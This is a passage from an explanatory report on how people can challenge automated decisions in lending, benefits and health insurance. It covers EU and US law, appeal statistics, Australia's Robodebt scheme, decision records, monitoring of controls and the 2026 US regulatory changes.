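| California | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in a significant decision | Opt-out beforehand or an appeal to a person afterwards | Most bank data on loan applicants is exempt |

### Where the EU directive has become national law

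A directive requires each EU country to pass its own law, and many missed the deadline of 20 November 2025. The new rules apply from a year after that date. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 countries, according to Infobae's *Bruselas da un ultimátum a España para adaptar las normas europeas* (2026). On 1 October it sent a second, more serious warning to 16 countries that had still not reported complete legislation, including France, Spain, Poland, Ireland and the Netherlands. They had two months to respond before the Commission could take them to the CJEU.

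Ireland has since followed with regulations that took effect on 20 November, according to Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026). Austria's new act was due to start on the same day, according to Fellner Wratzfeld & Partners' *The Consumer Credit Amendment Act* (2026), and Bernitsas' *Greece's New Consumer Credit Framework Is Now In Force* (2026) confirms that the Greek law took effect that day. Belgium's parliament had adopted its act in July (CMS's *New European rules on consumer credit transposed into Belgian law*).

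The Dutch bill passed the House of Representatives on 6 October but was still in its final stages at the end of that month, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Status CCD II* (2026). Spain's government had approved only a preliminary draft by 1 October.

Germany passed its law in May, and most of it was due to take effect on 20 November. Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung nach CCD II* (2026) describes the new rights to an explanation and a review as applying to "automated decisions", though this may just be loose wording in a press article. If a national law were that narrow, a lender could again avoid the review by having an underwriter take part in the decision, which the word "involves" in the directive should prevent.

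A customer in a country that hasn't passed a law implementing the directive can't normally enforce the directive against a private bank. A court there should interpret existing national law in line with the directive where it can. The customer also still has her rights under the GDPR.

### Disputing a credit report

In the United States, a refused borrower often has to start with the credit bureau. If a lender refuses her because of a credit report, it must name the bureau, and she can get a free copy of the report if she asks within 60 days. When she disputes an entry, the Fair Credit Reporting Act generally gives the bureau 30 days to investigate. The bureau must correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate or can't verify.

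The bureau usually passes the dispute to the company that supplied the entry. If that company only compares the entry with its own records, it will confirm any mistake those records contain. Even if the bureau corrects the report, the lender doesn't have to reconsider the loan, so the borrower may have to apply again.

The procedure is also designed to correct factual errors. A borrower who missed two payments because she was in hospital can't have them removed from her file, since the record is accurate. She can add a short statement to the file, but scoring models normally don't use it.

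The CFPB received about 2.7 million complaints about credit and consumer reporting in 2024, roughly 85% of all its complaints. Complaints don't show how many reports are wrong, since some people complain about accurate entries and many people with errors never check their reports. A 2012 Federal Trade Commission study is old but gives a better estimate, because the agency helped 1,001 consumers review their reports, including people who would never have complained on their own. About one in five had an error that a bureau corrected after a dispute, and about one in 20 moved into a better risk category as a result.

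### The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service

A British customer who is unhappy with a bank or insurer complains to the company first. The company normally has eight weeks to give a final response, and the customer then has six months to take the case to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for her. An ombudsman's final decision binds the company if she accepts it. If she rejects it, she can still go to court.

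The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances, so it can examine the judgment behind a decision as well as the facts, whether software or a person made the decision. This partly fills the gap in Article 22C, which gives a customer no protection if an underwriter took a real part in the decision.

The service received about 305,000 complaints in the year to March 2025, around 50% more than the year before, largely because of a dispute over commission on car finance. It upheld roughly a third of the complaints it resolved. Tens of thousands of the new complaints came from people who said a lender should have refused them credit they could not afford. Refused applicants have less evidence to show the ombudsman than these customers, who have debts and payment records. The ombudsman is also generally reluctant to replace a lender's legitimate commercial judgment with its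 own, so complaining to it is a better way for a refused applicant to prove unfair treatment than to get the loan.

### What appeals reveal about refusals nobody appealed

The best recent figures on how often people challenge refusals come from American health insurance, where Medicare Advantage plans usually require advance approval for expensive treatment. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those they reconsidered.

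Like the reversal rate in the nH Predict lawsuit, the 80.7% covers only the cases that people appealed. The share of all denials that insurers reversed was only

$$0.115 \times 0.807 \approx 0.093$$

or 9.3%, about 380,000 requests. Nobody appealed the other 88.5%, about 3.6 million. Suppose that every reversal corrected an error and that every denial upheld on appeal was right. If all the unappealed denials were also right, 9.3% of denials were wrong. If they were all wrong, the share was 9.3% + 88.5%, or 97.8%. The appeal figures fit anything in between.

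Neither extreme is plausible. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would put the error rate among denials that weren't appealed below 80%. But some patients don't appeal because they are too ill, don't know they can, or have a doctor with no time for the paperwork, and their cases may be just as strong.

Even the 9.3% minimum may be too high. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. In that case, the insurer could have been right to deny the request based on what it had, though it could also have phoned the doctor to ask for the document.

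A random sample of unappealed denials would narrow the range far more than additional appeal data. If independent doctors reviewed 400 of these denials and found 60 wrong, the estimated error rate among them would be 15%. Adding the reversals would bring the estimate to about 23% of all denials, plus or minus roughly three percentage points.

The figures cover all denials, and KFF's data don't separate those made by a doctor, a clerk, a fixed rule or a model, so none of this measures the accuracy of AI. A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approve or deny using technology such as AI.

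### Why 67% isn't a fall from 81%

In August, KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gave an overturn rate of 67% for Medicare Advantage in 2025. KFF had to calculate this figure from different data, so it doesn't necessarily mean that insurers became stricter on appeal.

The 2025 figure covers standard requests but not urgent ones. It comes from six large insurers with 69% of enrolment, some of which may have combined several levels of appeal. Insurers didn't have to publish the number of appeals, so KFF weighted their percentages by how many members each plan had.

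That weighting alone could explain a difference of this size. For example, if one insurer reverses 90% of 9,000 appeals and another with equal membership reverses 40% of 1,000, together they reverse 8,500 of 10,000 appeals, or 85%, but the average weighted by membership is 65%. Real insurers' reversal rates differ about as much. In the 2025 data, Centene reversed more than 90% of appealed denials and Kaiser Permanente reversed 40%. The year before, members of Kaiser's plans had appealed only 1.6% of denials.

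Appeal success rates also vary by type of care. In traditional Medicare, the government-run programme, 64% of appeals over medical equipment succeeded in 2022, but only 22% of those over certain hospital outpatient services. An insurer's overturn rate can therefore rise just because its members start requesting different types of care.

In the 2025 data, the overturn rate was 47% in privately managed plans under Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. If a Medicare Advantage plan upholds a denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two programmes. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that this gives plans a reason to review the first appeal more carefully. The programmes also cover different patients, so the automatic review may explain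 only part of the difference in overturn rates.

### Who has to prove what

It is reasonable to expect a loan applicant to show what she earns, since she has the payslip and the bank doesn't. Expecting a customer to provide the evidence is harder to justify when an organisation wants to take away something she already has or make her repay it. The organisation is then claiming that she did something wrong or wasn't entitled, and it often has powers to obtain records that she can't get.

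The burden of proof matters most for people who don't respond. Suppose an agency sends 1,000 debt notices, of which 400 are wrong, and half of the people wrongly charged can find the documents to disprove the debt. If the claimant has to disprove the debt, 200 people will repay money they never owed. If the agency has to prove it, the agency will have to make more phone calls and drop some correct claims. That costs taxpayers money, but the agency can choose which claims are worth investigating, while the 200 people can do nothing about payslips they didn't keep.

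A customer should need much less proof to trigger a review than to overturn a decision, in line with Huang and Grote's distinction between the two. Once the review is open, the agency can use its own powers to find the missing evidence.

### Whether to wait for the result

A challenge may take months, so it matters whether the decision takes effect in the meantime. Suppose an agency wants to stop a benefit of €900 a month, reviews take two months, and 40 of the 100 claimants who challenge will win. Paying everyone during the reviews would give €108,000 to the 60 who lose, while stopping payments would withhold €72,000 from the 40 who win.

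The agency could lose more money than the family, but it can recover some of its loss over time and spread the rest across all taxpayers. A family that goes without €1,800 may lose its home. For benefits people live on, it is therefore usually better to continue paying by default, unless there is clear evidence of organised fraud. The agency should tell the claimant before the review begins whether she might have to repay the money, so that she doesn't take on a debt unknowingly.

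When an applicant challenges a loan refusal, the bank has nothing to suspend, but it can hold its quoted interest rate open in the meantime so that the applicant doesn't pay more because of the bank's mistake if the challenge succeeds.

Customers need enough time to get their data and some advice before the deadline for a challenge, and they should be able to challenge late if the decision letter never arrived. The organisation also needs a deadline for responding, with a consequence for missing it, because an insurer that holds on to a disputed payment gains from delay. Urgent cases need a much shorter response deadline. Medicare Advantage plans typically answer a first request in about a day, but a standard appeal before treatment can take up to 30 days, so patients whose health could suffer from the wait can ask for a decision within 72 hours.

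### People who don't complain

A successful complaint is often evidence about other people's cases. Suppose a bank finds that its software misread an applicant's payslip because her employer uses an unusual layout. The bank may have refused 60 of her colleagues because of the same mistake, and perhaps three of them complained. It should find all 60, rerun their applications and write to them, because the other 57 won't learn about the mistake if the bank treats each complaint as a separate case.

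For the most serious outcomes, it may be better to review the decision without waiting for a complaint. UK law already requires this when police or other law enforcement bodies withhold the usual safeguards for a significant automated decision, which they may do for certain reasons, such as protecting an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. A benefit agency could reconsider its decisions in the same way before stopping anyone's payments.

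An agency can also make challenges easier by accepting them by phone and paying independent advisers to help people who struggle with forms. If complaints rise after such a change, more people may be finding the process, so the rise doesn't prove that decisions have become worse.

### Using AI to decide the challenge

Du, Li and Huang (2026), in *Reviewing the Reviewer*, tested a language-model system on appeals from blocked sellers on a large e-commerce platform. A first reviewer had rejected each appeal, and a more senior reviewer then reexamined it. The senior reviewers often reversed a decision because they had done additional checks, such as confirming that an invoice was genuine. Overturned cases had about 2.4 times as many recorded checks as the others.

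This is a problem for a model that sees only the original file. The language model matched the senior reviewer in 70.8% of cases when asked to decide directly, and in 87.5% when it had to tie its reasoning to specific checks and could ask for more information. The full system, which also used the steps that had resolved similar past cases, matched in 95.8%. These percentages correspond to 17, 21 and 23 cases out of 24, so the test was probably very small. They also measure agreement with the senior reviewer, who could be wrong.

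In live use, the system agreed with the senior reviewer in 132 of 136 cases. Du and colleagues emphasise that it never reinstated a seller whom the reviewer kept blocked, which is the error the platform worries about. Their figures also imply that it rejected one seller whom the reviewer reinstated, which is the more serious mistake for a customer.

For loans and benefits, the most useful feature is the request for more information. Software could check a challenge within minutes and request a missing document, such as a hospital letter. It could also correct an obvious error and approve the application. But a person should make any decision to reject the challenge. The customer may already have had one automatic refusal, and the EU and UK rights to human intervention would mean very little if software could also reject the challenge.

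### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used no machine learning and ran at full scale from 2016 to 2019, got most of these choices wrong. The welfare agency compared the income that benefit recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income from the tax office. If the figures didn't match and the recipient didn't supply other evidence, the system averaged their annual income over the period they had worked, often the whole year, much as Michigan's MiDAS had averaged quarterly earnings.

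Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 between July and December, lost her job, and received benefits from January to June. The system would spread her earnings evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, assigning A$1,000 to each of the 13 in which she had truthfully reported no income. If that income would have cut her benefit by A$400 a fortnight, the system would calculate a debt of A$5,200.

The letter asked her to check her annual income, and the A$26,000 was correct. If she confirmed it without adding the dates, she could trigger the calculation that produced the false debt. A procedure for correcting facts could not protect her because the mistake was in the rule.

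To disprove the debt, she needed payslips or bank statements, sometimes from five or six years earlier, although the agency had advised people to keep payslips for only six months. Before the scheme, agency staff could use their legal powers to ask employers for the records. The government saved itself that work by leaving it to recipients, many of whom had moved, lost touch with a former employer or worked for a business that no longer existed.

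Some people never received the first letter because it went to an old address, and early letters left out the phone number of the team that dealt with the scheme. The agency could use private debt collectors and take money from tax refunds, so someone who missed the letter might learn of the debt only when the agency took money from her refund.

Some people won their challenges at an outside body, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. From 2017, its members ruled in individual cases that averaged income alone couldn't prove a debt. The tribunal could cancel the debts in the cases it heard, but it couldn't stop the scheme. The government didn't appeal to a court, where a loss could have set a precedent, and it continued to use averaging against other people.

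The Australian government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone in November 2019, only after Deanna Amato had challenged such a debt in the Federal Court. It had taken about A$1,700 from her tax refund, and it conceded that it had had no lawful basis for the debt. When the court approved the settlement of a class action in 2021, the judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, most of whom had never taken a case to the tribunal.

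## Records, monitoring and changes to the controls

An organisation that discovers a mistake like Robodebt's income averaging has to find everyone the mistake affected, including people who never complained. It can do this only if it recorded how it reached each decision. It needs the same records to notice that a control is failing and to predict what will happen if it moves a cut-off.

### The record of one decision

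Take the car-loan applicant whose payslip the software misread, this time at a bank that sends scores between 7.1% and 12.6% to an underwriter. After her challenge, her record might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Annual income €24,000, with an image of the payslip; two missed payments, from the bureau's file of 3 March |
| Versions | Payslip reader 2.1, credit model 4.3, policy rules of 1 February |
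| Score | 12% |
| Cut-offs in force | 7.1% and 12.6%, approved by the credit committee on 10 January |
| Recommendation | Decline |
| Reviewer and time spent | Underwriter 27, nine minutes; opened the credit report but not the payslip |
| Decision | Decline on 6 March; no override, so no override reason |
| Notice | Sent on 6 March by post and email; reasons given: missed payments, income |
| Challenge | 12 March: she earns €28,800 |
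| Result | 15 March: income corrected, new score 9%, approved by underwriter 14 |

The bank has to keep the figure the model used, even after correcting it. If the €28,800 replaces the €24,000 in her customer file, nobody can later explain why the bank refused her. Staff should correct a record by adding a dated entry and leaving the old one in place.

This record shows the applicant which income the bank used and that the underwriter never looked at the payslip. The model's version number is more useful to an auditor, who can take 100 records, run the stored inputs through the stored version of the model and check that the scores match. The auditor can also compare the cut-offs with the committee's minutes and count how often underwriters leave the payslip unopened.

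If a court needs proof of what the bank knew and did on 6 March, an entry made that day is better evidence than an underwriter's memory three years later. In a discrimination case, the court may compare the applicant with people in similar finances who got the loan, so the bank needs records of its approvals that are as full as those of its refusals. If, as alleged, Earnest had no practice of recording its exceptions, it would have struggled to explain why similar applicants got different outcomes.

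US lenders generally have to keep records of consumer credit applications for 25 months under Regulation B, but an applicant can sue under ECOA for up to five years. A bank that deletes everything after 25 months may therefore lack the records it needs to defend a later claim. In the EU, by contrast, the GDPR prohibits organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need them.

Some systems make an evidence record much harder to complete. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes such a record and compares four types of system, without testing real ones. Systems based on fixed rules can fill in every field, those that combine rules with machine learning can fill in only some, and those that use machine learning alone can fill in very few. The record doesn't work for AI agents, because several agents may share a decision, the evidence is stored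 in different places and it is unclear who was responsible. An agent may also respond differently to the same file on a second run, so the bank has to store the agent's output, instructions and permissions, along with every action it took in other software.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, issued *Super Intelligence* (2026) on 4 November to tell its examiners what to consider in this area. The title is the US government's new term for AI. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the document covers records sufficient to reconstruct an AI system's significant actions but creates no new requirements for banks.

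### Measures that reveal a failing control

A bank can calculate most of the usual measures directly from these records. Each can reveal a problem, but a normal result doesn't rule one out.

| Measure | What a change may reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Referral rate | A faulty document reader, or a different mix of applicants | It stays at 12% if referrals for score fall from 9% to 6% while referrals for conflicting data rise from 3% to 6% |
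| Overrides from decline to approve | Distrust of the model, or pressure to lend | It can rise because a stricter cut-off makes the system recommend declining more borderline cases |
| Overrides from approve to decline | Risks the model misses, or prejudice | A low rate can affect many people: 2% of 7,000 recommended approvals is 140 applicants |
| Later default of overridden loans | Overrides that ignore real risk | New loans look safe because nobody can be 90 days behind in the first month |
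| Overturn rate | Decisions that don't survive a second look | It falls from 40% to 20% if a simpler form raises challenges from 100 to 400, although the bank now corrects 80 decisions instead of 40 |
| Time to decision | A growing queue, or reviewers who skim | If software decides 88% of cases at once, the median stays at seconds even when referred applicants wait a month |
| Differences between groups | A rule or reviewer that is harder on one group | Two groups can have equal approval rates although one waits far longer for them |

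A bank should also compare defaults on overridden loans with the model's predictions for the same borrowers, at the same age of loan. Comparing them with the bank's overall default rate can mislead. Suppose 4% of all borrowers default, but 9% of those whom underwriters approved against the model's advice do. With the car-loan bank's break-even rate of 10%, the overridden loans still make a profit.

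Differences between racial groups are hard to measure in the US because Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about race, except for mortgages. Lenders often estimate it from surnames and addresses. These estimates put some people in the wrong group, which can make a real gap look smaller.

The measures are more informative together. If the payslip reader fails, the bank should see more referrals for conflicting data, and then more successful challenges about income. A bank that looks only at the totals may miss both increases. The bank still needs the random sample to check automatic refusals that nobody challenges, because the other measures reveal little about them.

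### Why appeals make poor training data

Customers who appeal are a very unusual group, which matters if a bank wants to retrain its model on a few thousand decided appeals, using the "right" or "wrong" label on each one. Hardly anyone appeals against being approved, so the data contain almost no wrong approvals. Refused applicants who appeal tend to have the time, the documents and some confidence in dealing with banks.

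Suppose the bank refuses 500 applicants in long-term jobs and 500 recent immigrants, and 100 refusals in each group are wrong. If 40 of the wrongly refused applicants in long-term jobs appeal, but only five of the immigrants do, and all 45 appeals succeed, the data will show error rates of 8% and 1%, although the true rate is 20% in both groups. A model that treats every refusal that wasn't overturned as correct would learn to be more lenient to applicants in long-term jobs but not to recent immigrants.

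Appeal outcomes can be misleading labels for retraining. A successful appeal shows that a reviewer changed the outcome, but it doesn't show that the customer will repay. The reviewer may have relied on a hospital letter that isn't part of the model's input, in which case two applications with identical data will have opposite labels. If the reviewer upheld a refusal because she trusted the model, retraining on that decision reinforces the model's original prediction.

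Statisticians sometimes correct for such gaps by weighting, but that would be unreliable here. If one in 20 wrongly refused immigrants appeals, each successful appeal could count 20 times. The bank doesn't know the actual rate because it doesn't know who was wrongly refused, and the one who appeals may not resemble the 19 who don't. It is better to use appeals to find faults, such as a payslip layout the software can't read, and to retrain on randomly selected cases with known outcomes.

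### A cut-off as a controlled setting

An employee can change a cut-off in a few seconds, and the change can alter the outcome for thousands of people. It deserves at least as much control as one large loan. An analyst might propose the change, and a risk manager who isn't judged on loan volume or queue length might approve it. In an emergency, an employee on duty should be able to pause automatic outcomes without waiting for approval.

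The first test is to rerun recent applications with the new setting. This shows how many outcomes would change, in which direction and for which groups, but not whether people the bank had refused would have repaid. The bank can then apply the new setting to a random tenth of applications for a month and compare the results. For a change that could stop someone's benefit, it is safer to keep using the old setting and record what the outcome would have been under the new one.

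The approval should also state when the bank will restore the old cut-off, for example if refusals run 20% above the replay's prediction. Restoring it is quick but doesn't help the people already refused under the new one, so the bank also has to list them and decide their applications again. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC framework suggests similar steps when an AI system "misfires": identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each and have someone independent verify that the bank has finished.

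According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), examiners may regard activity outside a system's approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. That seems right for cut-offs too, because even if one unauthorised change happens to improve lending, the next may not.

### A cut-off moved to clear a backlog

For example, after six months, the queue at the lender with 1,200 referrals a month has grown to 720 people. One Friday, the head of operations lowers the upper cut-off from 12.6% to 11%, intending to restore it once the queue is gone.

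About 200 of each month's referrals score between those two figures, and software now refuses them. It also refuses 120 of the 720 people in the queue, some of whom have waited weeks for an underwriter. The remaining 1,000 monthly referrals take 333 of the 360 available hours, which leaves the underwriters 27 hours a month for the backlog. They clear it in about eight months, but nobody remembers to restore the cut-off.

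After a year, the software has refused 2,520 people whose files an underwriter would otherwise have read. If their average risk of default was 12% and the underwriter was as accurate as assumed earlier, she would have approved about 1,770 who would have repaid and 150 who would have defaulted.

The bank's monthly report shows only improvements. The referral rate is down from 12% to 10%, the queue has disappeared and defaults have fallen slightly. The reviews would have earned the bank about €23,000 over the year, which is too little for anyone to notice the loss. The change also turned decisions by an underwriter into automatic refusals, which in the EU need an exception under Article 22, and the head of operations probably didn't ask a lawyer.

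A replay before the change took effect would have shown the 200 extra refusals a month. The bank could then have paid for overtime or raised the lower cut-off instead. If it had still chosen the stricter cut-off, it could have set it to expire on a fixed date.

### When the system is withdrawn

A bank may have to switch off a model because it finds a serious error or because conditions change abruptly, as they did in the pandemic. Without the model, the same lender's underwriters could handle only 1,080 of 10,000 applications. The lender therefore needs a fallback it has already tested, such as using an older scorecard for small loans while underwriters take the urgent and difficult cases. It should rescore pending applications that the faulty model scored, and tell other applicants how long the delay will be.

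The bank must also keep the withdrawn model in working order, away from live decisions, because customers will continue to challenge what it decided.

US examiners have started to ask about "kill switches" and plans for failures, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a June report based on unnamed sources. The OCC framework also mentions fallback procedures and ways to suspend an agent, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*.

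### The US guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7, American bank supervisors' 2011 guidance on managing models. The new text is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

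SR 26-2 keeps the main ideas of SR 11-7. A bank should normally validate a model before first use and monitor it afterwards. Validation includes examining the model's design and comparing its outputs with real outcomes. If the bank urgently needs to use a model before validating it, it should consider limiting its use. The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get the model changed.

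But it applies to less, and less firmly:

- The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The earlier figure was $1 billion, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).
- It excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving".
- It excludes software that only follows fixed rules, unless statistical, economic or financial theory underlies the rules.
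- Examiners won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, although they can still act on violations of law and unsafe practices.

A knockout rule like Earnest's green-card requirement therefore probably falls outside the guidance. A cut-off on a model's score is harder to classify because, although it is a fixed rule, a badly chosen cut-off is a misuse of the model, and the guidance warns that even a sound model is risky if a bank misuses it.

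The case for the change is that, as Orrick reports, examiners and banks had applied SR 11-7 more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks. A community bank with one simple scorecard gains little from an elaborate validation programme. The case against it is that it dropped or weakened useful controls. Orrick notes that the new text no longer discusses override analysis or early-warning measures, and puts less weight on separating the people who validate a model from those who build it. SR 26-2 also defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so a bank could follow it carefully and still ignore wrong declines, which cost the bank little.

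The exclusion of newer AI also drew criticism. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objected that the exclusion left bankers to work out the risks of agents by themselves. The OCC's November framework partly fills this gap for the banks the OCC supervises. Its examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers and AI-assisted underwriting in the second, according to Legal 500.

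In April the agencies also promised to issue "in the near future" a request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI. They don't appear to have done so by the end of November. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes a different request, published by the FDIC, that mentions agentic AI but concerns examinations of banks' IT.

### The 2026 change to Regulation B

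Regulation B stopped recognising disparate impact on 21 July 2026. Disparate impact is discrimination through a policy that looks neutral but falls more heavily on a protected group. For example, a bank might refuse anyone who has lived at their address for less than two years, and this might exclude 10% of White applicants and 25% of Black applicants. Under the old text, the policy could be unlawful even if the bank meant no harm. The bank had to show that the policy met a legitimate business need, and could still lose if a less harmful policy would have met that need equally well.

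The new text says that ECOA contains no such test. A neutral rule now breaches Regulation B only if the bank designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage a group. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* adds that the CFPB narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and stopped for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes. The duties to give reasons for a refusal and to keep records are unchanged.

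As quoted in Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*, the CFPB bases its case on ECOA's wording, arguing that the statute doesn't mention disparate impact or contain the "effects-based language" found in other laws. The Federal Reserve Board added the disparate-impact test to Regulation B in the 1970s, relying on legislative history.

Opponents reply that ECOA bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, a phrase the Supreme Court used in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) when it recognised disparate impact in employment. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* adds that the Senate's report on ECOA cited *Griggs* with approval, and that Congress amended the law several times over five decades without removing the disparate impact test.

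Whether ECOA covers disparate impact is a closer question than either side suggests. The employment statute in *Griggs* covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker, and ECOA has no equivalent words. But Congress knew how the Court had read the employment law and seems to have wanted the same approach for credit. A court will have to choose between the wording and that history, and since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling it no longer has to defer to an agency's reading of a statute.

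Two lawsuits challenge the rule, which applies unless a court sets it aside. Two non-profit groups and two companies that help lenders test for bias filed the first in Washington on 27 May. The companies have a commercial interest in the outcome, though they know the testing well. These plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the rule, and the written arguments run until 12 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit on 29 October, according to Rouzer (2026), *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

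Disparate impact remains unlawful in much of US lending. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, so an applicant can still bring one to contest a refused mortgage or home-improvement loan. HUD proposed in January to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but that wouldn't overturn the Court's ruling. For car loans and credit cards, applicants have to rely on state law. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws, while Mississippi has no credit discrimination statute.

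A lender that operates nationally therefore still has good reason to test its rules and cut-offs for unequal effects. Testing might help it find a rule that predicts default as well as the residence rule does and refuses fewer of the people that rule excludes. Its lawyers may worry that a test that finds a gap would give a plaintiff evidence, but the residence rule would exclude the same people whether or not the lender had tested it.
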